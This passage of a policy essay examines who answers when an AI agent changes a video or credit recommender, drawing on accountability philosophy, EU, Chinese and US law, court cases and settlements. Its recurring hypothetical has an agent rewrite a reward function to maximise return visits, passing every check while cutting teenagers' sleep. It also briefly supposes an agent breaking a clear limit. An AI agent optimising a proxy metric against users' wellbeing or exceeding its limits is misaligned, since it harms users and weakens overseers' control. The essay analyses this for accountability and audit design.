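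Version records would let an auditor connect a result to the system that produced it. For each recommendation, or at least a random sample, the company would need to keep:

- the versions of the model, code, filters and any language-model prompts
- the effective weights, as well as the configured ones
- the experiments that the user was in
- the candidates that the ranker scored, with their scores

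A separate audit trail would record when each version went live, how many users received it, who or what proposed it, who approved it and on what evidence. If an agent made the change, the record should include the code itself as well as the agent's description of it.

Existing rules cover only part of this. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, lists change logs among the documentation covered by the EU's data-access rules. Those logs describe changes to the data that researchers receive, so they can miss a complete change to the ranker if its data tables keep the same format.

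Auditors would also have to test the records. They could choose 1,000 past recommendations at random, have the company run the recorded versions on the recorded inputs, and check whether the same videos come out in the same order. Any mismatch would need an explanation, such as a quota system that nobody had listed. The company would have to store old models and sensitive viewing data securely, which is expensive, so keeping a random sample for a year or two is more realistic than keeping a complete archive. The auditors should choose the sampling method, and the company should not know in advance which recommendations they will check.

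## Who answers for a decision no person made

Good version records can show which change reached which viewers and who approved it, but not whether that person, someone else or nobody should answer for the result.

In a variant of the earlier example of late-night viewing, a video company tells an agent to increase visits to its app, and the agent rewrites the reward function to favour videos that bring viewers back within an hour. The change passes every check, and an engineer approves the launch after looking at the metrics for nine minutes. A year later, researchers establish that the change makes heavy teenage users sleep half an hour less a night. A director chose the goal, data scientists chose the protected metrics, and a vice president let the agent run live tests, but nobody decided that teenagers should sleep less.

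### Many hands and a missing one

Thompson (1980) described an older form of this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is morally responsible. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little superiors may control, and blaming the whole organisation lets each member escape blame. Thompson prefers to judge each person by what they contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. By that test, several people at the video company have partial excuses. The director didn't know what the agent would write, but did know that visits can rise for bad reasons.

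*Accountability in a Computerized Society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) adds three obstacles to accountability that come with software: people treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Attributing a change in a recommendation system to "the agent" would be a new way of blaming the computer. One of the paper's cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of faulty software.

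Inside a company, the people who contribute to a decision often work in different departments. Joshi and colleagues describe firms that split one agent between a product team in charge of the model, engineers who run the infrastructure and compliance staff who write the policy. If someone later challenges what the agent did, none of them can work out who authorised it. Joshi and colleagues cite a call from several countries' cybersecurity agencies for a durable record of what each agent did and under whose authority. Such a record would identify the people involved, but someone would still have to judge their responsibility.

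Matthias (2004) argues in *The Responsibility Gap* that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for what they could control and foresee. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, and the machine itself can't be held responsible.

This argument fits a ranker's choice of a particular clip for a particular teenager at one in the morning much better than it fits the new reward, which is a few lines of code that a person could have read. Someone reading it might have asked why viewers would come back within the hour. Even though nobody could have predicted the half hour of lost sleep, anyone could have seen that the test didn't measure sleep. If a company lets agents change its feed faster than people can read the changes, it is responsible for much of its own ignorance.

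### The engineer and the director

The engineer is easy to blame because their name is on the approval. Elish (2019) calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both emphasised human error, although the automated systems had limited what the operators could understand and control.

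The description fits an engineer who had nine minutes to decide and saw only the agent's metrics, but not one who had a week, suspected a problem and approved the change anyway. Firing the first engineer wouldn't give a replacement any more time.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2015) replies to Matthias that a responsibility gap opens or not depending on how people decide who is responsible, not on the technology alone. A society can insist that those who design and deploy a learning system answer for it, even if they can't predict everything it does.

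Baum and colleagues develop a version of this for agents, which they call strict moral answerability. Someone who has an agent act for her owes an explanation to those affected, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. The director would have to explain why the company pursued visits and why it had no measure of sleep, even if the director had taken every reasonable precaution.

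Baum and colleagues also draw on a theory of "meaningful human control", which requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand its capabilities and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. The video company may have no such person, because the engineer who understands the code can't change the goal, and the director who can has never seen the code.

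They distinguish four kinds of failure, each of which points to different people. The examples and the last column are illustrative:

| Failure | Example | Who should answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The company asked for visits and forgot sleep | The director and the data scientists |
| Translation | It wanted to protect sleep, but the software only capped total viewing time | The engineers who built the cap |
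| Compliance | The agent broke a clear limit on late-night recommendations | Whoever gave it the means to do so |
| Inspection | Late-night use rose in the logs and nobody looked | The manager in charge of inspection |

The case as described is mainly a failure of specification. I find the reply to Matthias convincing here, because the company chose the goal, gave the agent its authority and profits from the visits. But answerability alone may not change what the company does. A director could give the teenagers' parents an eloquent explanation and carry on as before, unless someone who can impose consequences is also listening. Courts and regulators can impose them, though the law determines what they can ask about.

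### What one person can demand

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions about a person that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

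Refusing an online loan application clearly meets that threshold, and playing a prank clip before a bread lesson clearly does not. A recommender for jobs or credit may or may not meet it. European regulators say in their guidance that targeted advertising usually doesn't, but that repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice make the article harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use when deciding on loans. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without protection, because the agency would say it had made no decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

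This is a legal answer to the problem of many hands, and it could apply to rankers too. A recruiter who receives 400 applications in ranked order and reads only the first ten is drawing strongly on the ranking, and the other 390 applicants probably have a good argument that software rejected them.

The second ruling, from February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the competing interests.

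The words "actually applied" matter when agents keep changing the model. If an applicant asks in June about a refusal in March, the company has to explain the March version of the model, even if an agent has replaced it four times since.

People may also value human involvement for its own sake. Safin and Balta cite research in which people thought decisions fully delegated to AI were less fair than decisions a human helped to make.

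The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people who post content a narrower right. A platform that removes or demotes a post for being illegal or breaking the platform's rules must tell the poster why, and whether software made the decision. If the poster complains, the platform can't use automated means alone to settle the complaint. The woman whose herbal tea video lost half its score under a health rule would therefore be entitled to reasons, but a baker whose bread lesson lost half its audience because of a new reward function would not, since ordinary ranking isn't a penalty.

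Moffatt v. Air Canada is a simple case of a company trying to shift responsibility to its software. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the discount. It then suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

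The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The case was unusually easy, though, because Moffatt had a record of one false statement and could calculate what it cost him. A teenager who loses sleep to a recommendation feed can't identify any one recommendation that caused the harm.

### European duties on the system

The DSA's rules on recommenders deal with the whole feed. The largest platforms must explain their main ranking parameters, offer an option without profiling, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must assess those risks at least once a year and before deploying a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also have compliance officers who are independent of the teams that run the service, and the head of compliance must report directly to the company's management, so a platform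 can't claim that compliance was nobody's job. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the blue verification badge, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not ranking. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a system based on Grok, which shows that replacing a ranker can itself attract scrutiny. The finding against TikTok's main feed in November, described in the previous section, is the closest to the case of the sleepless teenagers. But it is preliminary, and TikTok can contest it before the Commission decides on a fine.

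Private groups can also enforce some of these duties. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ruled in the group's favour and ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. That would help prevent moral crumple zones, since an overseer's lack of authority would be evidence against the employer. Baum and colleagues argue that setting an agent's limits in advance could count as oversight under Article 14.

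Few recommenders are high-risk under the Act, however. The high-risk list covers systems that target job advertisements, rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or are intended to influence how people vote. It does not cover ordinary video feeds or shopping recommendations. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

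These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 14 would not apply to a video feed on either date.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may reach further. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will cover products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects, including medically recognised psychological damage, even if they were not negligent. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. Claimants must still show that there was a defect and that it caused the harm, and courts have yet to decide whether ordering videos in a harmful way counts as a software defect.

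China regulates recommendation algorithms more directly. Under rules in force since March 2022, providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations, and may not use models that induce addiction or excessive spending. Services able to shape public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities and report changes to the registered details within ten working days. An agent could rewrite a reward function many times in that period, but the provider would have to report this only if it changed the registered details.

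### American immunity and its limits

In the United States, the main obstacle to suing a platform over its feed is Section 230, part of a 1996 law. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie, the injured person can sue the user but usually not the platform. It is less clear whether Section 230 protects the platform's decision to recommend the lie.

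In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who unintentionally hanged herself after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge". The court held that recommending the video was TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect the company from certain claims about it. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether TikTok was to blame.

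Other courts disagree. In M.P. v. Meta (2025), a different federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. The US Supreme Court considered whether Section 230 covers recommendations in Gonzalez v. Google (2023) but decided the case without settling the question.

Anderson also creates a difficulty for plaintiffs. If recommendations are the company's own speech, the company may lose its immunity but gain the protection of the First Amendment, which limits government regulation of speech. In a 2024 case on content moderation, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners leave a language model to decide what is hateful. A company's claim to be speaking may weaken as it delegates more, and an agent that rewrites the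 reward function to maximise visits is even less obviously a speaker than an editor's algorithm.

Plaintiffs have increasingly avoided the question by suing over design. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) describes how lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. focused on features such as autoplay. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

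Negligence suits the case of the rewritten reward because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. The jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, so "no employee knew" is a weak defence if the agent's log showed teenagers' late-night use rising and a careful company would have read the log.

### A harmful algorithm that the court left alone

New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) covers recommendation in more depth than the Los Angeles verdict. The state had sued Meta over harm to children. A jury found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. In August, the judge also found that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's health and safety. He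 ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment.

The evidence included Meta's own research. According to a 2019 internal document, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek to exploit children, belonged to teenagers. The judge concluded that algorithmic recommendations connecting adults with adolescents did the most significant harm of this kind. He also found that content recommendations could create harmful feedback loops. He held that Section 230 was no defence because the state's claim concerned Meta's design, not what other people had posted, and cited Anderson in support.

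Yet the judge refused to order any change to the algorithms' design. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and compared them to putting a factory into receivership to reduce its pollution. He thought an order directly changing how the platforms display content would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He was also reluctant to restrict features that competitors outside the case could keep using.

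So Meta has to pay for harm its algorithms contributed to, but it can keep the algorithms. These outcomes can fit together because a court can judge the damage a ranker has done without knowing how to build a better one. If a judge tried to set the score weights, an agent would soon change them again.

The judge did restrict some results. Meta may never recommend an account belonging to someone under 18 to an adult who isn't already connected to it. It must also limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram, about three hours a day. A person must review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. Meta can't weaken the required protections while the order is in force unless the state or the court agrees.

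According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), the order applies only to children in New Mexico, and Meta, which plans to appeal, has no deadline to introduce the measures.

### Settlements

Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that $12 billion is guaranteed and roughly $5 billion depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers' access at night and to let them switch to a chronological feed without personalisation, which is close to what the DSA already requires in Europe.

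An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the attorneys general will be able to question the company much more closely than the public can.

Other companies have settled too. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million, according to *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026). In early November, Snap became the last of four companies to settle with two teenagers whose trial was about to begin in Los Angeles. That trial was meant to be a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

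Settlements pay people sooner but set no precedent and leave the main legal questions open. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, because a plaintiff will struggle to show that a specific feature harmed her. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win, to avoid the risk of a massive verdict.

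Agents could make causation even harder to prove. If a feed goes through a hundred experiments a week, a teenager who used it for three years was using a product that kept changing. But every live test also compares people who got a change with people who didn't. If the company measured late-night use when it tested the new reward, its records would be better evidence than most plaintiffs have had.

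### The bank guidance that leaves agents out

American banks have long had official guidance on managing the risks of their models, including models that choose which customers see which credit offer. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators on 17 April, replaced a version from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", in which critics examine a model throughout its life. The critics need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made, requirements that few launch reviews of video feeds would meet.

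A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two regulators, gives the same reason. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools still fall under the general expectations for managing risk at banks, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about them.

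Suppose a bank's agent rewrites the ranker that selects credit card offers. Because the ranker is a conventional model, the guidance covers it and recommends validating it, but the guidance excludes the agent that decides what the ranker should reward. The bank could therefore follow every recommendation about the ranker and have no policy on who may tell the agent what to optimise.

The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

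Regulators have given agents some attention. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of agents and what it calls "Super Intelligence", with sections on human control, accountability and independent challenge. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, has published questions and risk tiers for examiners. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving agents out of their guidance.

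### Changes too small to trigger a duty

None of these laws excuses a company because an agent wrote the code. But many of their duties are triggered by a specific event, and an agent's change may not count as one. The table shows how these duties apply to the reward that brings viewers back within the hour.

| Duty | What it attaches to | Effect on the new reward |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | One decision with serious effects on a person | None for a video feed |
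| DSA, reasons for demotion | One post that breaks the law or the rules | None |
| DSA, explanation of ranking | The feed's main parameters | New explanation only if a main parameter changes |
| DSA, systemic risk | The whole service | Assessment before launch only if a critical impact is likely; otherwise within the yearly one |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design of a high-risk system | None for a video feed |
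| China's recommendation rules | The service and its registered algorithm | Ban on inducing addiction applies; new filing only if registered details change |
| American negligence law | Harm from a lack of reasonable care | Possible liability afterwards |
| New Mexico order | Specific results and features | Limits on hours and notifications still apply; the reward itself is free to change |
| US bank guidance | Conventional models at large banks | None for a video feed; for a credit ranker, covers the model but not the agent |

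The word "critical" in the DSA is sensible, since a platform that had to write a risk assessment for every experiment would write thousands of worthless ones. But small losses can add up here too, as they did for podcasts in the audio app. If an agent launches 50 changes in a year and each reduces sleep by 36 seconds for teenagers who use the feed heavily, no single change is critical, but together they take away the same half hour. The yearly assessment should reveal the total if the company compares the feed with last year's rather than last week's.

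The AI Act has a similar threshold for the systems it does cover. A company must have a high-risk system assessed again after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption works for a job ranker that retrains every night on new data, but it is harder to apply to an agent built to find changes nobody planned. A company might try to describe the agent's whole range of possible changes in advance, and a regulator would then have to decide whether "may modify the reward function" is specific enough to count as a plan.

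Rules about results avoid some of these problems. The New Mexico ban on recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults applies to every version of the ranker, whoever or whatever wrote it. An outsider can use simulated accounts to check compliance, and an engineer can enforce the ban with a filter that the agent has no permission to edit. Lost sleep is harder to ban because the recommender doesn't display it. A regulator could instead limit the recommendations teenagers get after midnight, which would be easy to check but would also restrict teenagers who work evening shifts and sleep late.
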